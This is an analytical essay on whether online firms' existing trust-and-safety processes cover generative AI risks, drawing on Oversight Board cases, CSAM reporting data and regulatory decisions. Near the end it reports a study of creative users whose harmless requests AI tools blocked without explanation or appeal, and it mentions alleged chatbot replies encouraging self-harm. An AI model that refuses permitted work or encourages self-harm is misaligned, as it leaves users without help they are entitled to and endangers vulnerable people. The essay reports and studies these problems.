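# When firms claim that existing safety processes already cover new AI risks

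## What are a firm's existing safety processes, and what makes an AI risk new?

A firm that runs an online service usually has standing procedures for preventing harm: rules for users, software that looks for violations, people who review them, engineers who fix security flaws, and some kind of check before a product launches. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) brings such a firm new risks when the firm builds it into products or when users post what it has made. Firms often respond to questions about these risks by pointing to their existing procedures. How well those procedures cover a risk depends on what each step does and what is new about the risk.

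At a social media firm, most of these procedures belong to trust and safety, the part that writes rules for users, detects and reviews violations, and acts on them. In 2010, Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook were deleting posts by hand using a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024). Willner replaced the checklist with rules that eventually ran to hundreds of pages, and thousands of moderators, mostly employees of outside contractors, enforced them. Facebook later added classifiers, which are models that score content by how likely it is to break a rule, and other large platforms followed.

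### One post, from rule to revision

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The case reached the Oversight Board, which Instagram's owner, Meta, set up to review its content decisions. The Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, describes the post's path through almost every stage of the trust-and-safety sequence.

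The sequence starts with a written rule, Meta's ban on "non-consensual intimate imagery". A post must meet three conditions to count. The imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. There must also be a sign that the person did not consent. Meta accepts a vengeful caption or comment, an independent source such as police records or media reports, or a report from the person shown. Meta added AI-generated imagery to the wording in October 2025, a month after this post. Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires firms to publish rules like these and describe the tools and human review used to enforce them. The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services.

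The day after the post went up, an automated system that looks for harmful content likely to spread detected it. Such systems learn from reviewers' past decisions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes them as very good at finding the same content over and over. Firms also do this by hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files. A few days later, two users reported the video as pornography.

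No person looked at it. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers, according to its *Detecting violations*, but software decides what they see first, based on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Software also settles some user reports without a human. Meta does this for a sensible reason, having found that when reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, they often spent too much of it on trivial or harmless posts. But a correct report can sit in the queue unread, as both reports did here.

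One of the two users appealed to Meta, again got no review, and then appealed to the Board. Meta's specialists watched the video only when the Board raised the case. They found no violation and restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was a real person, because she had not reported the video. She had already closed her account. Meta also told the Board that the post would have been a violation if she had reported it.

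Meta found no violation, so it imposed no penalty. If it had removed the video, it could have put a strike on the account. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a Facebook account normally gets a warning for its first strike, a one-day ban on creating content for its seventh, and a 30-day ban for its tenth. Breaches of the more severe policies, including the one on adult sexual exploitation, can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and a single post of child sexual exploitation can be enough to lose an account.

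The Board overturned Meta's decision and required it to remove the video. It held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default and found that the video met all three conditions. The DSA, an EU law, gives users a more formal route for appeals. A person who reported a post has at least six months to complain about the outcome, and the firm may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can then go to a certified outside body, whose ruling does not bind either side.

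The Board described no referral to the authorities in this case, but the law requires one for some harms. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) obliges firms that learn of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it, as soon as reasonably possible, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse. The DSA's reporting duty covers more kinds of crime. A firm that hosts content must promptly tell the police or courts when it suspects a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. This duty leaves a good deal to firms' judgment, and the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* covers a seven-week consultation, in late 2025 and early 2026, on which parts of the process needed clarifying.

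The last stage is revising the rule. The Board wanted Meta to count AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a sign of non-consent, to let users name trusted people who could report on their behalf, and to give this abuse its own category in the reporting forms. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the firm's reply that September, labels all three "assessing feasibility". Meta said the first was unworkable within the structure of the rule because some people willingly share such images of themselves. On the second, it said it cannot easily verify who is authorized to report for someone else. These difficulties are real, but revision has been slow on smaller points too. In 2024 the Board had asked Meta to replace the word "photoshop" in a related rule with a broader term, and almost two years later Meta was still working on the language. Just Security noted that retraining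 moderators after a rule changes can take months more.

These processes change over time. Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would hand more enforcement to newer AI systems wherever they consistently beat its current methods in tests. People will still write the rules, make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, and inform the police when the law requires it.

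### Product review, software security and release rules

Trust and safety mostly deals with things users have already posted. Firms also point to three processes that do their work elsewhere.

In a product review, staff ask before launch how people could misuse a feature or come to harm through it, and change the design if they need to. Product development is the first of five areas in the field's international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). The others are governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, drafted the standard and wrote that a practice that works for one service may not suit another, and that because risks change, the ways of reducing them need room to change too.

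Information security has its own standards. Security teams look for flaws in code, take reports from outside researchers, rank the flaws by severity and release fixes. This process suits defects that an engineer can find and repair.

Firms that develop AI models have release rules as well. They test a model, decide which safeguards it needs, and publish a system card, a report on the released model's testing and safeguards. Several also follow a frontier safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each one requires.

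Posts, product features, code flaws and models need different kinds of inspection, so a firm that says "our existing processes" will handle a risk has told readers little unless it names the process.

### What a coverage claim can mean

A coverage claim is a firm's statement that an existing process is enough to handle a new AI risk. A process is "existing" if the firm ran it before the AI product or risk appeared. Meta came close to making a coverage claim when it told the Board that it would keep removing intimate imagery that met its current signals and would assess the rest under its other policies. X, the social network, has said that its rules cover AI-generated content. *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*, an August 2025 World Economic Forum article, argues more generally that the risks may be new but "the practices that can address them are not". On this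 view, chatbots may call for different answers than social media did, but the way to assess a risk and weigh the trade-offs of a new feature is the same.

Three statements often run together in claims of this kind:

- **Forbidden:** a rule prohibits the harm.
- **Detectable:** a process can find the harm and stop it.
- **Shown to work:** the firm has evidence that the process does find and stop it.

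A firm can establish any one of these and still lack the next.

A firm may have a rule that appears to cover a new AI risk but does not. In a 2026 case, someone altered a news interview with a young women's health campaigner so that she appeared to hold an official post and to give advice on eating while consuming junk food. Meta has a rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, but it explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that it had left the video up because the rule did not cover fabricated conduct. The Oversight Board overturned that decision in September. Before the ruling, Meta could truthfully have said that it had a rule on manipulated images of private people, even though the rule, as Meta applied it, did not protect this woman.

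The Instagram video shows the gap between the first two levels. On the Board's reading, Meta's rule already forbade the post. But a private person could in practice show lack of consent only by reporting the post herself, and the person depicted had no account. Meta can also receive reports and not act on them. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, very similar to one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. Six users reported it, but Meta reviewed none of the reports, and the post drew more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

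The third level needs a measurement, and the figures that firms like to publish are often the wrong ones. Suppose that users post 1,000 videos that break a rule. Software finds 190 of them, users report another 10, and the firm removes all 200. The firm can truthfully say that its software found 95 percent of the removed videos before users reported them, even though 800 remain online. Facebook (2019) argued for a better measure, prevalence, which reflects how often people see violating content, including content that nobody detected or reported. A firm can estimate prevalence by having reviewers check the content shown in a random sample of views. However, reviewers count only the violations they recognize. Meta's own specialists watched the Instagram video and found nothing wrong with it, so reviewers would have marked it as clean if it had appeared in a sample.

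Comparing a new method with an old one is also useful, but it only measures their relative performance. Meta reported that AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. That is good evidence that the new method is better at this task, but it doesn't show how much both methods missed.

### Four ways for a risk to be new

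Asking whether a risk is new means asking four questions, and the answers can differ for the same product. Several of the best examples come from *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), which reports on workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism.

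*Is the harm itself new?* A child-safety expert described seeing a new set of nearly photorealistic, AI-generated abuse images of a victim who had been abused years earlier and was by then an adult. The expert, who had seen much abuse material, considered this worse than other AI-generated abuse imagery.

*Is the scale or speed new?* Romance scams are old, but a scammer used to have to message each victim over a long period. Now one person can use a dashboard to oversee chatbots that message many victims at once.

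An AI risk can be new because its cause is new. Firms write content rules on the assumption that a user made the harmful content. But when a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm, as several people have alleged, the firm's own product wrote the words, and there may be no malicious user to penalize.

A familiar risk can be new when it arises in a new setting. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of search engines archiving people's conversations with AI. Leaks of private information are familiar, but this one happens between two services, so the team at either firm might reasonably think the other is responsible.

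An existing process may not cover an AI risk even when the type of harm is familiar, because AI can create more work than the process can handle. Kelley and colleagues recall that in 2023 NCMEC received a million reports in one day for the first time. A single viral meme caused the surge, and NCMEC coped because software could cluster the reports. Generative AI could produce a million different images, and clustering would then be of little use, even though the crime and the number of reports would be the same. One participant said that the volume of reports and content to assess sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated.

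A largely Google team gathered this testimony from invited experts at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025, so it is better evidence of how the strain arises than of how large it is. The experts also expected AI to help defenders eventually, and there are signs of that. One of Meta's newer systems stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This supports the view that firms can adapt, but it gives less support to the claim that existing processes already cover new AI risks, because Meta got the result by changing its process.

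### Why "the law already covers AI" is a different claim

Existing law often applies to AI, and people sometimes cite this to defend a coverage claim. But the law determines who must answer for a harm, and a firm's process may still fail to stop something plainly illegal. The Oversight Board tied the Instagram video to Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Mexico has legislated against digital violence, including non-consensual intimate imagery, and the other two treat the use of deepfakes as an aggravating factor in a crime. The video stayed up for about nine months. A firm's process can also be stricter than the law, as when Meta removes a good deal of adult nudity that many countries allow.

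An existing law can require a firm to go beyond its existing safety processes. The World Economic Forum article noted reports that the European Commission would soon designate ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine under the DSA, which already governed social networks. The designation would oblige OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to carry out a new assessment of the service's risks.

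## Why do firms say that existing processes are enough?

A firm that claims its existing processes are enough is more likely to make a narrow statement about its rules, staff or users than to say outright that an AI product needs no new safeguards. It leaves readers to conclude that the risk is under control. The narrow statement is often true, but the conclusion also depends on an assumption that the firm usually leaves unstated.

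### Five forms of the claim

Some firms say their rules apply to content however it was made. YouTube, in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* (November 2023), wrote that its Community Guidelines cover every upload "regardless of how it's generated". TikTok takes the same position in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, and X has made similar statements. The principle is sensible because a fabricated video can frighten or humiliate people as much as a genuine one. But it only establishes that the firm forbids the content, and it is enough only if rules written for human-made posts also cover the harmful things people make with AI. Neither YouTube nor TikTok relied on its existing rules alone. YouTube added a requirement to disclose realistic AI-made video and a way for people to request the removal of imitations of their face or voice. TikTok banned AI likenesses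 of children, and of private adults who have not given permission.

Firms also say that their existing teams and tools can handle new AI risks. In May 2025 TikTok launched a feature that turns a photo into a short video. According to TikTok's *Introducing AI Alive* (2025), moderation software checks the photo, the written prompt and the finished video before the user sees it. TikTok checks the video again when the user posts it, and other people can report it like any other post. YouTube's chief executive made a similar argument in January 2026 about "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content. *From the CEO* (2026) describes a plan to build on the systems YouTube uses against spam and clickbait.

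The firms assume that AI content will trigger the same detection systems as older content. That is plausible for repetitive videos that channels post in bulk. YouTube could test it by measuring how much low-quality AI video its systems miss, but the letter contains no such figure. TikTok's claim is stronger because TikTok also applies its tools to prompts and to AI output before the creator sees it, and neither check is possible for an ordinary upload.

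Google has argued that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, resemble what Search already offered. It brought them to EU users in 2025. In a risk assessment for the European Commission that August, Google (2025) wrote that they give faster access to "the same information that's always been available on Search". They use Search's core ranking and safety systems. Google also ties their text closely to web pages, which it compared to the goal of snippets, the short extracts that Search already showed.

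Overviews do resemble snippets, which gives Google good reason to reuse its ranking and filtering. But an overview is new text written by Google's own model, whereas a snippet quotes a website, so an overview can be wrong even when every page behind it is right. Google wrote that such errors, known as hallucinations, are "very rare", but didn't give a rate. Errors in overviews matter more than errors in an ordinary list of links because, as Google acknowledged, users may find Search's special features more credible. Google did test for problems specific to generative AI before launch. Elsewhere in the assessment, it conceded that AI "will introduce new risks and will require new approaches". YouTube, which Google owns, had used the same words in 2023.

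A firm may also say that a process aimed at something else already deals with the risk. The best-supported example is from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that Meta's "existing policies and processes proved sufficient" to reduce the risk from AI content. Part of his argument concerned covert influence campaigns, in which networks of fake accounts pose as ordinary users. Meta looks for these networks by how the accounts behave, so it matters little whether a person or a model wrote their posts. Meta took down around 20 new networks that year and found that AI had made them only slightly more productive.

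Unlike most such claims, Meta's claim that its existing processes were enough came after the event, the 2024 elections, and with data. AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified during the major elections, though that figure leaves out anything they missed. This is decent evidence that Meta coped with AI in those elections, but it did not rely on old processes alone. In the month before the US election, Meta rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of the candidates and President Biden, a safeguard that could not have existed before the generator did. Since January 2024, it had also required some political advertisers to disclose their use of AI.

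Finally, a firm may say that responsibility lies with the user, as it does with an upload. In 2024 YouTube was offering creators Dream Screen, an experimental AI tool for short videos. YouTube's *Our commitment to responsible AI development* says creators are "ultimately responsible" for making sure that what they publish meets the rules, though YouTube also blocks some prompts. Holding the user responsible is reasonable when a person sees the result and then decides whether to publish it. It works less well when the harm happens before anyone publishes anything. A chatbot's reply reaches the user as soon as the model writes it, and the user may be the person it harms.

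### The best case for relying on existing processes

David Sullivan, who wrote the August 2025 World Economic Forum article, is the founding executive director of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, so he represents the profession whose methods the article recommends. His case is still a good one. In *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, he makes the general point that firms will handle unknown risks better if they learn a few lessons from earlier ones.

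Many of the harms are old. The World Economic Forum article lists non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the most pressing AI risks, and firms were fighting both long before chatbots. A team that has worked on them already knows much about what offenders want, how victims come to harm and which authorities to call.

The strongest reply comes from Katia Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology firms against online child sexual exploitation. Potapov argues in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that older platforms distributed harmful content, whereas a generative AI platform helps to make it. The harm may then happen where the firm cannot see it. Someone might use a chatbot to write a personalized sextortion message, which threatens to release sexual images unless the victim complies. A filter for explicit content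 would miss the message if it contained nothing explicit, and the offender would send it on another service. New capabilities can also create risks in combination. If a firm adds voice cloning to a text tool, a scammer can write a script and deliver it in the voice of someone the victim trusts. Potapov recruits members for the coalition and so has a reason to stress how unprepared AI firms are. But the sextortion example holds however common the problem is, because it shows that a filter for explicit content can miss a harmful message.

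Experienced staff also know how to weigh a new feature's benefits against its dangers, and Sullivan thinks this calculation is the same for chatbots. Snap's experience with My AI, a chatbot in its Snapchat app, offers a partial test. Snap used a data protection impact assessment, a well-established form of written risk analysis that UK law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. It dated its first assessment 24 February 2023, three days before it launched the chatbot to paying subscribers.

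That October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, provisionally found Snap's assessments inadequate. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), one problem was that Snap had not assessed how generative AI changed the personal data it handled and what it did with that data. Before Snap opened the chatbot to everyone in April, about 35.5 percent of the chatbot's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5 percent of all daily UK Snapchat users in figures from 2024.

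Snap wrote a fifth version of its assessment that addressed the ICO's concerns, and the ICO accepted it and took no enforcement action. The ICO (2024) still called the case a "warning shot for industry" when it announced the outcome. Both sides can cite the case, because the familiar kind of assessment worked once Snap's staff used it to examine what the AI had changed, but in the ICO's provisional view they had not done this properly before launch.

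Sullivan's most practical point is that specialists in responsible AI and specialists in trust and safety often work apart. An AI team may test a model thoroughly but know little about how customers will use the product, while a trust-and-safety team knows the customers but not the model. Setting up another process for AI would repeat much of the work, and each team could assume that another had dealt with a problem. Sullivan therefore argues for joining the two kinds of expertise, which would make little sense if trust and safety could already cover AI alone. Sullivan also calls for safety work during product design and for regular updates to governance, so a firm that cites the article to defend an unchanged process has misread it.

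In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that older defences still work. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can learn to control by fairly ordinary means. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, because a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

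Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks targets at a large company, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and then uses the passwords they give away. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which a marketer might also make. Training it to refuse such requests would hinder honest users. Email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

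This argument is strong for phishing, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out several limits. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they made an exception for content that is harmful in itself, such as AI-made CSAM, and wrote that it is important for models to refuse such requests. An email filter can't undo the making of the image. They also expect older defences to need adapting and strengthening. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they accept that an attacker can cause harm without the slow organizational changes that a business needs to adopt AI. They note that the first internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are poorly defended now. They think defenders can keep up if governments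 and firms invest. A firm that makes a coverage claim goes further by saying that its defences are already good enough.

A firm may also cite defences that it doesn't run. An AI developer that points to email filters, for example, is relying on other firms' processes and may not know how well they work.

### Why a firm might claim coverage before testing it

Safeguards can fail in conditions that their makers did not test. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's critique of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes an example from that essay. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A firm that knows of such failures may still have reasons to claim that its existing processes are enough before it tests that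 claim.

The simplest reason is cost. A new process needs staff, tools and training, while publishing a reassurance in a blog post costs almost nothing. The penalty for being wrong may also be small. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the injury to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is extremely hard to trace to the product, and researchers still dispute the evidence. When harm is this hard to trace, a firm gains little commercially from paying for a test that might embarrass it.

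Tight launch schedules also push firms to rely on existing processes. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, launched one the next month and offered it to every UK user by 19 April. A firm on that schedule has little time to design a new kind of review, and its competitors may be about to launch something similar. Its staff can start an existing review the same day.

Liability can discourage a firm from recording that a risk is serious, because doing so can create legal duties. Under UK data protection law, a firm must consult the regulator, the ICO, before it starts processing personal data if its assessment concludes that a high risk remains after safeguards. Snap's first four assessments appeared to reach that conclusion about users aged 13 to 17, and the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law by not consulting it. If Snap had described the risk as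 familiar and manageable from the start, the question of consultation might never have come up. Internal research can also be used against a firm, since people who sue it may obtain the research in court. But liability also gives firms a reason to be careful, because customers or regulators can accuse them of misleading the public if they promise a level of safety they have not checked.

Habit may matter just as much, because people tend to assess a new product with the forms and categories they already have. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society groups, found that Meta's risk reports under the DSA relied heavily on its Community Standards, and so concentrated on posts that break rules and gave less attention to harms that come from the platform itself. The reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although their users and content differ. Staff may have nowhere to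 record a harm that involves no post if their form requires them to name the rule a post breaks.

### What theories of organizations predict

Three sociologists have explained how organizations come to overstate their control over danger. Their main cases don't involve AI, but each theory suggests something to look for when a firm claims that its existing processes cover new AI risks.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people about disasters nobody knows how to handle. The book's cases include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The planners had little relevant experience, so they treated a huge spill as a larger version of the small ones that crews had cleaned up, and a nuclear evacuation as similar to evacuations after other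 disasters. These comparisons made it look as if experts could calculate events that nobody could predict.

Under Clarke's theory, firms should rely most on resemblance where they have the least direct evidence. Google's comparison of AI Overviews with snippets is not a clear example, because Google had already run the feature in the United States and wrote that it had designed some safeguards around what it learned there. Clarke's cases are plans for events that have never happened, which cannot draw on such experience. The comparison would be closer to those cases if Google had offered it in place of a trial.

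Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what they had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. *Working Law* (2016) describes how judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. This is called symbolic compliance. Some of these measures did reduce discrimination, but an outsider could not tell which ones just by knowing they existed.

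The DSA gives firms similar discretion because it requires them to reduce systemic risks without setting one measure of success. Edelman's theory predicts that their risk assessments will list many safeguards and few results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (July 2026) found this pattern in Snap's and YouTube's 2025 EU assessments, which it compared with documents from US lawsuits. Both firms described parental controls and screen-time tools without disclosing how many people used them or whether they helped. According to the court documents, only 0.33 percent of teenage users had enrolled in Snap's main parental tool, and YouTube staff acknowledged in 2025 that they did not know whether reminders to take a break worked. The institute's earlier report, *Measuring Risk*, found similar gaps at Meta and TikTok. These findings mainly concern teenagers on social media, so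 they are only indirect evidence about generative AI. Documents made public through lawsuits also tend to favor the plaintiffs.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, engineers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Damage the designers had never intended gradually came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and argued that it happened through proper reviews by people following the rules.

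Applied to AI, Vaughan's theory predicts that firms will gradually extend their claims about what existing processes cover, using each launch without an obvious disaster as an argument for the next. Meta's experience in the 2024 elections could contribute to this, but it doesn't prove that the same safeguards will work in later elections, when anyone may be able to make much more convincing video. To check for normalization, an investigator would look for warning signs that staff recorded and later reclassified as acceptable.

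None of these theories can show that a particular firm acted in bad faith. Planners can believe in a fantasy document, an employer can sincerely adopt a policy that turns out not to work, and Vaughan's engineers thought they were being careful. Showing bad faith would take evidence of what people at the firm knew when they made the claim. An outsider could easily misjudge Snap's case, for example. Snap recorded a high risk to teenagers in its first assessment, launched the chatbot anyway and repeated the rating in the next three versions, which looks like a firm ignoring its own warning. But Snap said in a signed witness statement that its staff had recorded the rating in error, and the ICO accepted this.

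## Which assumptions of content moderation do generative models break?

Content moderation developed to handle posts that people write, film or copy. Its tools depend on five assumptions: a person made the content, it is a copy of something already known, other people can see it and report it, the firm can remove it before it does much harm, and human effort limits how much there is. None was ever completely true, but each was true often enough for the tools to be useful. Generative models weaken all five. Much of the best evidence concerns CSAM, because US firms must report it to NCMEC and specialist analysts count it.

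### A person made the content

When a firm's own model produces the content, the firm can still penalize a user who deliberately asked for something forbidden. But a user may also get a harmful answer to a harmless request, and penalizing that user would not fix the model.

AI firms have partly adapted their moderation rules to generative models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied the late-2024 policies of 14 US-based tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Social media rules govern what users post, whereas these policies cover both what users type and what the tool produces. They describe what the firm forbids, how it looks for violations and what it does about them, but they usually give few practical details and don't explain clearly how users can report a bad output or appeal a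 refusal. Earlier research had found that social media policies also left out appeals for most decisions, so AI firms seem to have carried this weakness over from social media.

The same researchers then read Reddit discussions about six of these tools, focusing on people who used them for creative work. The users' examples showed that the tools widely blocked malicious requests. Users also described many blocks they thought were unjustified, and they got little help understanding or contesting them. Reddit posts can't show how often either kind of block happens. A user has reason to complain publicly when a filter blocks a harmless poem, but reason to keep quiet after obtaining an illegal image. The study is therefore better evidence that filters block too much than that they let little harmful content through.

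Another assumption is that there is a user to identify in reports to the police. For a report to be useful to investigators, NCMEC generally needs the user's details, the imagery and a possible location. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent it more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in training data, but according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, these contained no actionable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC also named 12 firms for which more than half of reports lacked the information needed to locate the offense. Four of them offer AI products, but the list also includes Zoom and Grindr, so AI is not the only cause of poor reports. NCMEC noted that reports from Amazon AI Services and X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, improved significantly in early 2026.

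### The content is a copy of something already known

Hash matching works well against CSAM because offenders share the same files again and again. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that, historically, several hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files that NCMEC receives. The process has five steps:

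1. Analysts confirm that a file shows child sexual abuse. At NCMEC, they review it at least three times before adding its hash to the list for firms.
2. Software calculates the file's hash, or fingerprint. An exact hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, which summarize the visual pattern of an image. A resized or lightly edited copy then gets nearly the same hash as the original.
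3. NCMEC shares the hashes with firms, which don't need the images themselves. At the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 firms.
4. When a user uploads a file, the firm's software calculates its hash and compares it with those on the list.
5. If the new hash is close enough to a listed one, the software treats the upload as a copy. The firm can then block it and report it.

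The software can only find pictures that closely resemble one on the list, and it never works out what a picture shows. A newly generated image has its own arrangement of shapes and shades, so its hash will normally be far from all the stored ones, even if the image shows a child whose other images are on the list. This is because the hash describes the picture and not the person. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove CSAM online, often see new images of well-known victims, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

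Once an analyst has found a generated image, hash matching can find copies of it. The IWF puts realistic AI images on its hash list alongside photographs. Hash matching is still valuable enough that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has extended it to more sites, including pornography services, as the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* explains. But an offender can generate a new image instead of reusing one that has already been found.

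Hash matching also helps when a user uploads a known file to an AI tool to change it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 145,000 reports from 2025 in which users used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, though the reports included no text prompts. If the original file is on a hash list, the firm can block it before a model processes it. NCMEC does not say how many of these files were already on a list.

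Victims can face the same limit. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people create hashes of explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18, so that participating platforms can look for copies. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. But creating a hash requires the image file, and a girl whose classmate has made a fake image of her may never have had a copy.

### What classifiers add and where they err

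A classifier can flag an image that no analyst has seen before. Developers train it on many examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and it learns which features distinguish the two. The firm chooses a threshold score above which it removes a file or sends it to a reviewer. Firms already depend on classifiers for problems such as hate speech, where the wording varies too much for a list of fingerprints to be enough.

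AI firms can run classifiers on both a user's prompt and the model's output. Gao and colleagues explain that some newer filters, such as Llama Guard, instead use a language model with instructions and a list of harm categories.

If a firm lowers a classifier's threshold, the classifier catches more harmful files but also flags more innocent ones, which creates a lot of review work when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users upload a million files, 100 of which show abuse. A classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers must then look at more than 10,000 files to find 90 that show abuse. The firm can raise the threshold to reduce their work, but the classifier will then miss more abuse. How well a classifier protects people therefore depends partly on how many reviewers the firm employs.

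Classifiers also make mistakes when new material differs from the examples they were trained on. One child-safety expert in the workshops that Kelley and colleagues ran feared that firms would have to rebuild their detection tools if offenders switched to a different type of image generator. Offenders were mostly using diffusion models, a common type. The danger seems greatest for tools that detect traces left by a particular kind of generator. A classifier that detects the abuse itself may be less affected, since the subject of the picture stays the same.

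Investigators still need to know whether an image is AI-generated, because they have to work out whether a child is in immediate danger. AI images have become harder to recognize. IWF analysts used to mention an overly polished look as a clue, but in 2025 they found that many AI images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Firms also label few of the AI images they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorized more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the firms had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC added an option to mark content as AI-generated to its reporting form in October 2023. Some firms may have failed to recognize the images, and others may not have used the option.

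### How detection can fall when no tool gets worse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 10,000 abuse files, and its process catches 95 percent of the files analysts already know and 30 percent of newly generated ones. If the generated share rises from 1 percent to 40 percent and the rest are known files, the number caught falls from 9,435 to 6,900.

| | Generated share 1% | Generated share 40% |
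|---|---:|---:|
| Known files | 9,900 | 6,000 |
| Known files missed | 495 | 300 |
| Generated files | 100 | 4,000 |
| Generated files missed | 70 | 2,800 |
| Total missed | 565 | 3,100 |
| Overall detection | about 94% | 69% |

If moderation tools detect 95 percent of non-generated material and 30 percent of generated material, overall detection falls by 6.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise in the generated share, even though each tool works as well as before.

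Even if the firm's tool for known files caught every one, overall detection would rise only from 69 to 72 percent. To return to its original detection rate, the firm would have to catch about 93 percent of generated files instead of 30 percent.

The table also assumes that generated files replace known ones. If they were added to the original 9,900 known files instead, the service would receive 16,500 files and miss 5,115, about nine times as many as it missed at the start. The firm might not notice either change if it tested its process only on a collection of known files, because it would still measure 95 percent.

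The starting share is realistic in one respect, since AI accounted for about 1 percent of the abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025 (4,586 out of 449,298). But that figure covers only what the IWF found and recognized, and the share on a particular platform could be very different. The 40 percent is only an illustration. A firm that wants to claim its process still works would need to measure the share of generated images on its own platform and test its tools separately on new material.

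### Other people can see the content and report it

User reports depend on somebody seeing the content and objecting to it. When someone asks an AI tool for an abusive image, nobody else may see the result. The user won't report it, and the person it depicts may not know it exists. Private chatbot conversations raise the same problem with text.

Private messages already hide some harm from other users, so AI makes an old weakness worse. But a firm that runs an AI tool has one advantage over a messaging service, because it can inspect a request before producing anything. NCMEC counted more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt, and the firm had a chance to refuse each attempt.

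The advantage disappears when someone runs an open-source model on their own computer, because no firm sees the prompt or the image unless the user later shares it. A harassment expert convened by Kelley and colleagues described abusive users moving to open-source models as commercial chatbots added safeguards. Better filters at one firm may therefore push some offenders to models whose use no firm can monitor.

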